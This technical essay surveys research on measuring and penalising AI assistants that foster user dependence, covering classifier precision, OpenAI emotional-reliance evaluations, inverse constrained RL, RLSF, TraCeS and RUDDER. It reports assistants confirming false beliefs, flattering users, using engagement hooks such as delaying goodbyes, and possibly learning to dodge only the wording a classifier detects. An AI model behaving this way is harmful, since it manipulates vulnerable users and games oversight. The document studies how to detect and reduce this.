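A training cost based only on realised harm would miss too much. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they expressed no regret. Others may have regretted following the assistant's advice but never returned to say so. The team therefore thinks it probably underestimates the rates of realised harm. It had only a handful of confirmed examples for testing these classifiers, so their error rates are also uncertain.

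The largest limitation is that the team examined each conversation separately. A man who has asked an assistant to write every message to his girlfriend for six months could get the same rating as one who asks for help with a single difficult message.

The team looked at changes over time across all users, using more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. This could reflect changes in Claude, in its users or in who gives feedback. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so emotional conversations could become a larger share of the feedback without becoming more common overall.

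### Approval and preference models

Conversations that the classifiers flagged as having moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, probably because many of those users had expressed regret. A reward based on thumbs-up ratings would therefore discourage some harm that users notice and encourage harm that they don't. The evidence is observational, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply.

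Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model used in RLHF, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The team used 360 artificial prompts, selected because they tended to draw disempowering replies. For example, a user might ask the assistant to confirm a dubious claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and Opus judged which were disempowering.

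The researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling, which takes *N* replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger *N* selects more strongly for replies that the preference model scores highly. As *N* grew, the share of disempowering replies changed little. For comparison, the researchers simulated one preference model that always avoided disempowering replies and another that always chose them.

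So this preference model neither strongly favoured disempowerment, as raw user ratings might, nor removed it. To reduce it, a developer would need to add something to the training, such as a separate cost. The prompts were artificial and the judge was noisy, so the test can't show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's measurements of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them was at least 1.2 million people.

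OpenAI's written definition covers possible signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The definition is fairly close to harmful dependence because it includes damage to the rest of a person's life, though it doesn't require a loss of control. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would be 15 people among 10,000 users, far fewer than the 200 in the running example. But OpenAI counted only people who showed signs in their messages during a single week, so we can't tell from its figure how many users are dependent.

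OpenAI also tests whether its models' replies follow its rules on emotional reliance. In October 2025 it reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies on this topic by about 80% in real use. Clinicians compared replies in 507 difficult conversations and found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Experts who judged the same replies on emotional reliance and other mental health topics agreed 71–77% of the time, so the labels are uncertain.

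OpenAI has continued this testing in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), and has run a similar test on its voice models. The scores below are the percentage of replies that follow the rules.

| Test of emotional reliance | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations, October 2025 | GPT-5, August version: 50% | GPT-5, October version: 97% |
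| Difficult conversations, November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, October version: 98.6% | GPT-5.1 Instant: 94.5% |
| Artificial voice prompts | Advanced Voice Mode: 72% | GPT-Live-1: 91% |
| Long simulated conversations, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version: 98.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 96.1% |
| Difficult conversations with under-18s, August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version: 93.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 92.1% |

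Scores from different tests cannot be compared. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50% in October 2025 but 68.8% in November, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the test or the grading. The two falls in August 2026 were not statistically significant. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the test for under-18s.

Test results can also conflict with results from real use. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the difficult conversations (78.5% compared with 81.2%), but early measurements among real users showed an improvement. OpenAI says the difficult conversations are close to a worst case, and that measurements from real use have wide error ranges because undesirable replies are so rare.

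All these scores measure the assistant's replies, not what happens to users. An assistant could follow every rule about encouraging human contact, and a user could still gradually stop seeing friends because the assistant's advice is so good.

OpenAI has also begun to combine warning signs from several conversations, using a safeguard called safety context that can work with GPT-6 Astra. The tests OpenAI describes cover self-harm and violence. A similar system could help detect emotional reliance, which is often hard to detect from one message, but the company would have to keep more sensitive information about each user.

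### Why most flags can be wrong

When harm is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Three numbers determine how often a flag is correct. Let $\pi$ be the share of users or conversations that are affected, $s$ the share of affected ones that the classifier detects, and $f$ the share of unaffected ones that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

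$$
\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.
$$

In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 users are harmfully dependent. A classifier that detects 80% of them finds 160 and misses 40. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800, or 98 people, it flags 258 users in all, of whom 62% are harmfully dependent.

Harm is harder to identify in single conversations. Suppose one in 1,000 of the example's 900,000 conversations shows signs of harm. A classifier that detects 90% of these 900 conversations finds 810. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 899,100, it produces 8,991 false alarms, and only about 8% of its flags are correct.

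| What the classifier rates | Share affected | Detected | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the example | 2% | 80% | 1% | 62% |
| Users, if 0.15% are affected | 0.15% | 80% | 1% | 11% |
| All conversations | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Conversations on a high-risk topic | 8% | 90% | 1% | 89% |

OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The last row of the table shows why narrowing the search first helps. A developer could apply the classifier only to topics where harm is common, but would then miss people who become dependent through practical use.

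If one conversation in 1,000 is affected, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for at least half the flags to be correct. Testing a classifier on 50 harmless conversations could not show that it meets this target, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.09%, a developer would need about 3,300 harmless conversations without a single false alarm.

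A training cost can use an average over many conversations, which doesn't require every flag to be correct. If $r$ is the share of conversations that the classifier flags, the developer can estimate the share that are truly affected:

$$
\hat\pi=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.
$$

In the example, the classifier flags 1.089% of conversations, and the formula gives the true figure of 0.1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, $f$. If the developer believes $f$ is 0.9% when it is 1%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.21%. A new version of the assistant with a different writing style could shift the false-alarm rate by that much, and so appear to have caused or prevented harm.

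### Combining a user's conversations

Dependence is a property of a person, so it makes sense to combine the evidence from all of a user's conversations. Flagging a user whenever one of their conversations is flagged would work badly, because false alarms add up over many conversations just as they do over many messages.

Requiring several flags works better. Suppose the classifier flags 10% of dependent users' conversations and 1% of other users', and that its errors are independent. By requiring at least five flags in 90 conversations, the developer would catch about 191 of the 200 dependent users and wrongly flag about 21 others. Nine in ten of the users flagged would then be dependent, even though each conversation is weak evidence.

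In practice, a classifier's errors are rarely independent across one user's conversations. A novelist who spends three months writing about a woman in love with a robot might trigger the attachment scale every day. More of these conversations would increase the classifier's confidence without making it more accurate. The developer should therefore test the rule on whole user histories, using survey answers to identify which users are actually dependent.

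The developer would need about 60 confirmed cases to measure a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. If 2% of users are dependent and everyone answers accurately, that means surveying and linking about 3,000 randomly chosen users.

### Predicting harm before it happens

A classifier that recognises dependence when a user writes "I can't get through my day without you" describes harm that has probably already happened. To be a leading indicator, its score must predict which users will be harmed later. A developer could test this in four steps:

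1. Survey new users and set aside anyone who is already dependent on an assistant.
2. Score the remaining users' conversations from their first two weeks.
3. Survey them again several months later, including people who have stopped using the assistant.
4. Check whether the early scores predict new cases better than the first survey and the amount of use do.

Suppose the classifier flags 500 of 10,000 new users in the first two weeks. Three months later, 40 of those 500 are harmfully dependent (8%), compared with 160 of the other 9,500 (1.7%). The early flag would identify a group at nearly five times the risk of everyone else, but most flagged users would not be harmfully dependent. If heavy users without a flag also had a risk of 8%, the classifier might add nothing to a count of hours used.

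The assistant should treat flagged and unflagged users the same way during this test. If it encouraged flagged users to see friends and this worked, fewer of them would become dependent, and an accurate classifier would look inaccurate.

The developer should then repeat the test on other assistants and in other languages. Sharma and colleagues studied only Claude and checked their ratings only on English conversations. Another assistant might encourage delusions in a calmer style that the classifier doesn't recognise, or attract users with different problems. Ordinary expressions of affection vary between languages, so a threshold that works in English could flag too many people in another.

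Neither Sharma and colleagues nor OpenAI reports a test that links early classifier scores to harm measured months later. Sharma's team found that signs of realised harm were more common when users were strongly attached to the assistant or treated it as an authority. But the classifiers found these attitudes and the signs of harm in the same conversation, so the attitudes may not have come first. The year-long study by Suh and colleagues used early survey answers instead of classifier scores.

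A classifier that predicts later harm would be useful for deciding whom to survey or offer help. Using its score as a training cost requires more evidence, because a change that lowers the score may not reduce the harm, and the assistant may learn to avoid only the wording that the classifier detects.

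## Learning a cost function from few harm labels

A classifier can score every conversation, but a developer needs confirmed cases to learn which behaviour leads to harm. Each confirmed case comes from a harm label, which is a judgement that a conversation, or a user's whole history, involved harm. These labels are scarce because only 2% of users in the running example are harmfully dependent.

Two kinds of data could help researchers learn a cost function from so few cases. Demonstrations are records of how people behave when they already avoid causing the harm, as good counsellors do. Labelled histories show which relationships with an assistant ended in harm, but not which replies caused it. Researchers have built methods for learning from both, mostly for simulated robots.

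### Learning from people who avoid the harm

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues explain it with a cartoon in which a lion sits on the shorter of two bridges. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion takes the shorter bridge. If the agent sees an expert give up reward by taking the longer bridge, it can infer that something is wrong with the shorter one.

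The algorithm receives the demonstrations, the reward function and the cost budget. It then looks for a cost function under which the experts' behaviour would be the best available:

1. Guess a cost function.
2. Find the policy that earns the most reward under that cost.
3. Compare this policy's behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Raise the cost of things the policy does and the experts don't, then return to step 2.

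The loop ends when the policy behaves like the experts.

Anwar and colleagues use a hard constraint, which means that the budget is zero and some actions are simply forbidden. If $C$ is the set of forbidden actions, the likelihood of $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ is

$$
p(\mathcal D\mid C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb 1_C(\tau_i)}{Z_C},
\qquad
Z_C=\sum_{\tau}e^{\beta r(\tau)}\,\mathbb 1_C(\tau).
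$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory, $\mathbb 1_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory contains nothing forbidden and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the experts pursue reward. The total $Z_C$ sums over the permitted trajectories, so forbidding a rewarding action that the experts never take makes $Z_C$ smaller and the demonstrations more likely.

Suppose a user says goodnight and the assistant has three possible replies. A hook such as "one more thing" has a reward of 3, a plain goodbye has 1 and a curt "OK" has 0. The experts always give the plain goodbye, and $\beta$ is 1.

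| Forbidden replies | $Z_C$ | Probability of a plain goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 11% |
| "OK" | 22.8 | 12% |
| The hook | 3.7 | 73% |
| Both | 2.7 | 100% |

Forbidding the hook explains most of the experts' behaviour, because a reward-seeking assistant would otherwise choose it. Forbidding both the hook and "OK" fits their behaviour even better, although "OK" may be harmless. Maximising likelihood alone favours forbidding everything the experts happened not to do, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that favours fewer constraints.

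They tested the method on a small grid world and on simulated robots that had to stay out of a region they had not been told about. The robots matched the experts' reward and rarely broke the constraint. The team then gave the learned constraints to two different robots, one of them with two disabled legs, and these also performed as well as experts. Constraints from two simpler methods kept the new robots out of the forbidden region too, but they forbade so much else that the robots got less reward than ones that ignored the constraints. Similarly, an assistant that refused every personal conversation would have few recorded harms but would be less useful.

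Two features of this method suit robots better than assistants. Step 2 requires the algorithm to try each new policy, which is easy in a robot simulator, but nobody has a reliable simulator of a person's next 90 days. The likelihood also assumes that an action always has the same result, but the same reply can comfort one user and isolate another. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes later methods that allow an action's result to vary by chance.

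### Why many cost functions fit the same behaviour

Even perfect demonstrations don't determine the cost function. Liu and colleagues show an expert path that is equally consistent with three different forbidden regions. The size of a cost is also uncertain. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) gives an example in which costs of $a^2$ and $a^4$ both make $a=0$ the best action, but at $a=3$ the first is 9 and the second is 81.

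Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore try to recover the whole set of costs that fit. Under a hard constraint, they sort actions as follows:

- If the experts take an action, it has no cost.
- If the experts never take an action that would have earned them more reward, it must have a cost.
- If the experts never take an action that would have earned them no more, the demonstrations give no reason to assign it a cost.

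For an action in the second group, any positive cost is consistent with the demonstrations. So the demonstrations can show that counsellors avoid a certain reply, but not whether that reply harms one user in ten or one in ten thousand. A developer with a budget of 0.02 harmed people per user can't use a cost learned this way to check whether an assistant stays within that budget.

The third group is a problem if the reward changes. Suppose the current reward model already gives low scores to guilt-tripping, so experts gain nothing by doing it. The learned cost will then not penalise guilt-tripping, even if a later reward model gives it high scores.

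Experts may avoid an action because it is harmful or because it doesn't achieve what they want, and the algorithm needs to know the reward to distinguish the two. A counsellor might end every session after 50 minutes because another client is waiting. If the developer assumes that the counsellor only wants the client's approval, the algorithm will infer that long sessions are harmful. Liu and colleagues explain that most methods avoid this problem by assuming that the reward is given. The obvious candidate for an assistant is the reward model from RLHF, but counsellors weren't trying to maximise that reward.

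A developer could instead fold the cost into the reward as a penalty, but a penalty that works in one situation may not work in a new one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short path has a reward of 10 and a longer one has a reward of 9, and the experts always take the longer path. A penalty of 1.5 on the short path reproduces their choice by lowering its reward to 8.5. If the longer path's reward later drops to 8, the penalised agent will switch to the short path, while an agent that had learned a constraint against the short path would still avoid it.

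### Who could count as an expert

Counsellors, teachers and crisis-line volunteers have to help people without making them dependent, so they are natural candidates for demonstrating how to avoid this harm. But a counsellor who sees a client for an hour a week never has to answer the client's fortieth message of the day, or one sent at four in the morning. These professionals' habits may also do more to protect their own free time than to protect their clients. Someone would have to follow their clients for months to confirm that they avoid the harm, and that requires the same scarce labels.

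The assistant's own conversations with unharmed users would make poor demonstrations. In the running example, 9,500 of the 10,000 users suffered neither harm, and their histories probably contain nearly everything the assistant does, including the kinds of replies that harmed others. The hard-constraint method treats whatever appears in a demonstration as permitted, so it would forbid almost nothing.

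People who use an assistant heavily but stay in control are another kind of expert. They might stop at midnight or take weekends off, but a training cost has to apply to the assistant's actions rather than the user's.

A more realistic plan is to show experienced counsellors long histories and ask them to write the next reply. Their replies would reveal some things they avoid, such as delaying a goodbye, but not how the user fared afterwards.

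### From a verdict on a whole history to a cost for each step

Labelled histories come closer to the harm itself. The difficulty is that one label may cover hundreds of replies.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator watches an agent's run and labels each segment, which can be the entire run, as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps, but over a long segment this product becomes so small that training is unstable. For example, if each of 500 steps has a 98% chance of being safe, the product is about 0.00004.

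RLSF therefore copies the segment's label to every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. Given enough data, it estimates the chance that a step is safe as

$$
\hat p=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}},
$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the numbers of times that the same action in the same state appears in safe and unsafe segments. If the estimate is below one half, the step costs 1, and otherwise it costs nothing. Harmless steps that often occur alongside unsafe ones may get a cost by mistake. Truly unsafe steps never appear in safe segments, so they always get one. The method can therefore overestimate the total cost but not underestimate it, provided that the labels are right and cover every kind of step.

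This guarantee fails for relational harm because a harmful reply doesn't harm everyone. Suppose an assistant flatters 1,000 of the 10,000 users, and 100 of them become dependent, as do 100 of the other 9,000. Flattery then appears in 900 safe histories and 100 unsafe ones, so its estimate is 0.9 and RLSF gives it no cost, even though the flattered users are nine times as likely to become dependent.

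Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, keep the probabilities instead of forcing each step to be safe or unsafe. Let $P_t$ be the factor by which step $t$ changes the estimated chance that no violation has yet occurred. The chance that the whole history remains harmless is the product of these factors, and the cost of each step is the negative logarithm of its factor:

$$
\hat P(\text{harmless})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_t,\qquad \tilde C_t=-\ln P_t .
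$$

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is the form that a constrained Markov decision process needs. If a four-week history has factors of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the chance that it remains harmless is their product, about 0.36, so the chance of harm is 64%. Each week's cost is the negative natural logarithm of its factor. The cost is 0.69 for the third week and 0.11 for each of the others, so the third week accounts for more than two thirds of the total.

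The developer can't estimate these factors from a single harmful history, because any of the four weeks might have caused the harm, so it needs histories that differ. For example, the assistant might have encouraged some users in week 3 to confide in it instead of their friends, while other users had the same history except for an uneventful week 3, which adds no risk.

| History | Share that remain harmless |
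|---|---|
| All four weeks as described | 36% |
| Week 1, 2 or 4 uneventful | 41% |
| Week 3 uneventful | 73% |

Replacing week 3 raises the share that remain harmless from 36% to 73%, so its factor is 0.36 / 0.73, or about 0.5. With 100 labelled histories of each kind, this difference would be clear, but the difference between 36% and 41% could easily be chance.

Repeated checks on the same people also help. If 1,000 users have this history and the developer surveys them every week, about 900 will still be unharmed after week 1, 810 after week 2, 405 after week 3 and 364 after week 4, with the sudden drop in week 3. TraCeS can use such intermediate labels, although a label only shows that the harm began sometime since the previous check.

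The method assumes that a violation can't be undone. This holds if the label means "has become dependent at some point", but not if it means "is dependent now", because people recover. Low and colleagues also caution that the learned costs may not match the true ones. A step gets a high cost if it distinguishes harmful histories from harmless ones, whether or not it caused the harm. If dependent users often mention being tired, the method could assign high costs to the assistant's replies to those messages.

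### A budget for the learned cost

TraCeS doesn't require the true cost or the true budget. The developer chooses $d$, the share of histories that should be acceptable, and the budget becomes $-\ln d$. Low and colleagues used $d=0.9$, which gives a budget of 0.105.

The budget is stricter than the target for $d$. An average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so a policy that meets the budget also meets the target if the estimates are accurate, but a policy can meet the target and still exceed the budget. Suppose the estimator is certain that 98% of users are safe and almost certain that the other 2% are harmed. The policy easily meets a target of 90%. But Low and colleagues allow a cost of up to 7 for a single step, and if each harmed user has one such step, the average cost is 0.02 × 7 = 0.14, which is over the budget. When harm is concentrated in a few people,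 the developer should check the estimated share of harmed users directly as well as the summed cost.

### Results from simulated robots and cars

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks and three simulated driving scenarios. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels. In seven of the robot tasks, it gave one label per run of 500 or 1,000 steps. RLSF outperformed two other methods that also had to infer the cost. In seven of the 11 robot tasks, it earned about 80% or more of the best reward from an algorithm that was given the true cost. A cost function learned with one robot also worked about as well as the true cost for training a robot with a different body.

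The four hardest robot tasks and all the driving scenarios needed a label for every step. In the robot tasks, the agent touched obstacles so briefly that a label on the whole run gave little information about when the contact happened. In the driving scenarios, the untrained agent drove so badly that every long segment would have been unsafe. Relational harm could pose the same problem as the robot tasks if one conversation in 90 days causes most of the harm.

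Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks, each with a hidden limit of 25 on total cost. In the main tests, TraCeS received a label every 5 or 20 steps of each run. The table shows the number of tasks in which the trained robot's average cost stayed within the limit.

| Labelled runs used during training | Labels | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,600 to 8,800 | Regular checks, all correct | 12 of 12 |
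| 1,000 | Regular checks, all correct | 12 of 12 |
| 1,000 | Checks only every 100 steps | 2 of 4 |
| 1,000 | 10% wrong | 3 of 4 |
| 1,000 | 20% wrong | 1 of 4 |
| 5,000 | One label at the end of each run | 2 of 4 |

With 1,000 labelled runs, robots trained with a simpler estimator that directly learned a cost and a limit broke the limit in 10 of the 12 tasks. TraCeS therefore makes good use of limited labels, but the robots earned less reward with fewer labels. On a walking task, reward fell from 2,211 to 1,657 when the team cut the number of labelled runs from about 5,700 to 1,000. That 1,000 excludes the labelled runs that the team used to prepare the estimator. In a separate test on four tasks without this preparation, the robots stayed within the limit but usually earned less reward.

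The last row of the table most closely matches a single survey after 90 days, and its result is one of the weakest. Weekly or monthly check-ins would probably be worth their cost.

In the only test that used human judgement, a person watched a simulated two-legged robot and recorded whether it fell within 150 steps. After 100 labels per training run, the robot stayed upright in 66.7% of trials with TraCeS, 50.0% with RLSF and 33.3% with the simpler estimator. The team repeated the training only three times, and the results varied widely. A fall is also much easier to recognise than dependence.

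### Rare labels and labels that people dispute

The four-week example contains far more harm than a developer would normally see. If 2% of users become dependent over 13 weeks, the average weekly factor is about 0.998. To have an 80% chance of detecting a behaviour that doubles the risk from 2% to 4%, a developer would need about 1,100 labelled histories with the behaviour and 1,100 without it.

Wrong labels do more damage when harm is rare because, as with a classifier's flags, false positives can outnumber true ones. If the developer labelled all 10,000 users and got 5% of the labels wrong at random, 72% of its harm labels would be false. The robot tests don't show how well TraCeS would work with this many false harm labels.

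*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses scarce violations by having a language model write a cost function from a verbal description, with instructions to be slightly conservative and count near misses as unsafe. For dependence, a near miss might be someone who has tried and failed to cut down but has suffered no other damage. Near misses are more common than clear harms, so they would provide more labels. Some of these people will never be harmed, however, so the developer should mark near misses separately and check how many become dependent.

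Low and colleagues flipped labels at random to simulate errors, but real disagreement follows patterns. One labeller may regard any romantic roleplay as harmful, while another objects only if the user has stopped seeing friends. More labels from the first person won't cancel the error, and the learned cost will penalise roleplay itself. Labellers should therefore answer the definition's two questions separately, namely whether the person has lost control of their use and whether that use has damaged another part of their life. The developer can then see which answer they disagree about.

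### Choosing which histories to label

Both methods choose informative runs to label. RLSF selects a run when it contains enough situations that the evaluator has not seen before. In tests, this worked better than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. TraCeS selects runs whose estimated total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labelled runs, random choice led to breaking the limit on two of the 12 tasks, while TraCeS's rule did not on any. On several of the other tasks, random choice did just as well.

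An assistant's developer can find more cases simply by using usage data to survey heavy users at a higher rate. In the running example, 150 of the 200 dependent users are among the 1,000 heaviest users. If everyone answered accurately, a random survey of 1,000 people would find about 20 cases, while a survey of 500 heavy users and 500 others would find about 78. To estimate the total, the developer would count each surveyed heavy user twice and each of the others 18 times. But only about three of the 78 cases would be lighter users, so the cost function would learn little about people like the student who spends an hour a night with the assistant.

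Training also affects what the developer can learn next. Chirra and colleagues note that if the learned cost of a behaviour is too high, the agent avoids it and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The labels do reveal a cost that is too low, because the agent keeps doing the behaviour. If an assistant wrongly learned to avoid talking about grief, the developer might therefore never find out that those conversations were harmless. To collect this evidence, a developer could keep an earlier version running for a small random group of users, if that version is safe enough.

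### Putting a confidence level on the cost

A cost function learned from 20 labels deserves less trust than one learned from 2,000. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user set a confidence level, such as 90%, and then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

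The method defines a trajectory's safety as the share of people who would judge it safe, and represents uncertainty about this share with a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions. It scores the trajectory by a low point on the curve rather than the average. The original method estimates the curve by comparing the trajectory with expert demonstrations, but labellers' votes are a simpler example. If 18 of 20 labellers judge a history harmless, and every share was equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that the true share is above 0.77. If 180 of 200 do, the figure rises to 0.87, so the same level of approval earns a better score when more people have voted.

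The method can also indicate when there are too few demonstrations. With little data, the constraint has to be so strict that even the best policy under it may not be useful enough. The developer should then collect more demonstrations rather than lower the confidence level. But the guarantee covers only the uncertainty from limited data. If all the counsellors share the same mistaken habit, more demonstrations will raise the statistical confidence in a constraint that reflects that habit.

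### Attempts with language models

RLSF and TraCeS were tested only on simulated robots and vehicles, and Anwar and colleagues ran tests only on simulated robots and a grid world. Related work on language models has begun, but most of it covers interactions much shorter than a user's history with an assistant.

The closest match is *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025). Its method infers both a reward and a set of constraints from written demonstrations, and expresses the constraints in ordinary language so that a person could read and challenge them. In a small test with an agent navigating a text-based world, the method handled unfamiliar situations and adversarial prompts better than standard RLHF. Because it also infers the reward, it has to separate what experts want from what they avoid, and demonstrations alone don't provide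 enough information to do that.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats writing as a constrained decision process in which each word or part of a word is an action. It argues that human language already reflects constraints, such as not inciting harm. This is plausible for offensive or dangerous text but less so for dependence, because each sentence in a harmful relationship may be one that a kind person would write.

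Other researchers learn rewards from demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) review this approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. A recent example is PARED, from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which trains a simple classifier on a few developer-chosen features to tell experts' answers from a model's, then uses the classifier's score as the reward. A developer could inspect such a small model for signs that it penalises warmth or length, but it produces a reward to maximise, not a cost to keep within a budget.

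Work that learns a separate cost tends to rely on labels for individual responses. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for example, extends the approach of Dai and colleagues to models that handle images. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) covers several turns. A second model scores each turn, and the reward combines the average score with the lowest, so one terrible reply lowers the reward substantially even if the others are good. If nine turns score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the average is 0.82, but an equal mix of the average and the minimum is 0.46. Including the minimum doesn't help with slow harm, because every turn might score 0.9.

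An easy first experiment would use simulated users who become dependent according to a rule the researchers write, under which a few replies slightly raise the risk. The researchers could then give TraCeS only the final labels, at a harm rate of 2%, and see whether it finds those replies. If it misses them, that would be a good reason not to try it on real users. Finding them would show that the method can recover a rule of that kind, but real dependence may not follow such a rule.

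## Assigning a late harm to earlier actions

Suppose a survey on day 90 finds that someone has become dependent on an assistant that sent them 20 replies a day. Any of those 1,800 replies could have contributed, and the developer has to decide how much of the harm to assign to each. TraCeS learns this kind of per-step cost from labelled histories, but a new version of an assistant won't have 90-day histories until it has been in use for 90 days, and the developer may have replaced it by then.

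### How the time unit hides late harm

The discount factor applies once per step, so its effect depends on what the developer counts as a step.

| One step is | Discount factor | Weight of a harm on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 0.99 | 40% |
| A turn, with 5 turns a day | 0.99 | 1.1% |
| A turn, with 20 turns a day | 0.99 | 0.0000014% |
| A turn, with 20 turns a day | 0.9995 | 41% |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn and 20 turns a day, the harm keeps little more than one hundred-millionth of its size, so it would have almost no effect on training. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses "alignment myopia" to mean current training's narrow focus on immediate preferences. Discounting by turn would reintroduce that focus into a cost meant to correct it.

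Discounting by turn also gives the least weight to harm to the heaviest users. Harm to the person with 5 turns a day counts nearly 800,000 times as much as the same harm to the person with 20. An assistant could lower its discounted cost by drawing out conversations, because more turns would then come before the harm. Discounting by calendar day avoids both problems.

A developer could also stop discounting, but the estimates would then be very noisy, because each reply would be scored on everything that happened to the user afterwards, most of which had nothing to do with it. Suppose one kind of reply raises a user's risk of dependence from 2% to 2.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this from final outcomes alone, a developer would need about 315,000 histories with that kind of reply and as many without it.

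Temporal-difference learning is less noisy because it updates the estimate for each step using the estimate for the next one. But a late harm then takes many updates to affect the estimates for much earlier steps. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the resulting errors grows exponentially with the delay.

### Moving the cost to the steps that changed its prediction

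RUDDER instead moves the late cost to earlier steps. The developer trains a model $g$ to predict the final cost from the history so far, and charges each step with the change in that prediction:

$$
\tilde c_t=g(h_t)-g(h_{t-1}),
$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. Here is how it might divide one case of dependence, which costs 1 in total.

| Point in the history | Predicted chance of dependence | Cost assigned |
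|---|---|---|
| Before the first conversation | 2% | 0.02 |
| Week 2: the user mentions her divorce | 5% | 0.03 |
| Week 4: the assistant offers to be her main confidant | 12% | 0.07 |
| Week 7: the assistant persuades her to call her sister | 9% | −0.03 |
| Day 90: a survey finds that she is dependent | 100% | 0.91 |

Most of the cost falls on the last row because the outcome was still uncertain. Among 100 people with a prediction of 9%, about nine will have a cost of 0.91 in that row and the other 91 will have a cost of −0.09, so the costs cancel out. If the predictions are accurate, the developer can drop the last row and train on the smaller, less noisy changes before it.

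If the developer keeps the last row, the costs always add up to the original harm, even when the predictions are poor. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies then stay the same. In a constrained problem without discounting, the set of policies that stay within the budget doesn't change either. Better predictions only make learning faster.

The assistant did not cause the divorce, so the rise in week 2 shouldn't count against it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a watch repairer wants to know whether a particular brand is profitable. Bad weather raises delivery costs for every brand, so a model that identifies the weather's share can remove it. For an assistant, the developer could record the prediction just before and just after each reply and ignore changes that come from the user's own messages. The assistant's cost would then be 0.07 for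 week 4 and −0.03 for week 7. Methods that require non-negative costs can't use the −0.03, and rounding it up to zero would remove the assistant's credit for undoing some of the harm.

This separation can fail. Suppose the user writes in week 5 that she can't sleep without talking to the assistant. A model could learn to predict dependence from messages like that one and disregard the reply in week 4 that led to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. The cost would then be assigned to the user's message, and a developer who ignored changes in the prediction at users' messages would assign no cost to the assistant.

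RUDDER learned faster than standard methods on artificial tasks and Atari games, especially games with delayed rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews later variants, including one that spreads the total reward evenly over all steps. With 1,800 replies, that variant would assign the offer in week 4 the same share of the harm as a correction to the user's spelling.

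Recent work on language agents looks backwards from the outcome. *RELACE* (2026) takes an action that a model has already produced and compares how likely the model finds it with and without knowing how the episode ended. The idea is related to Bayes' rule:

$$
\frac{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{harm})}{P(\text{reply})}=\frac{P(\text{harm}\mid\text{reply})}{P(\text{harm})}.
$$

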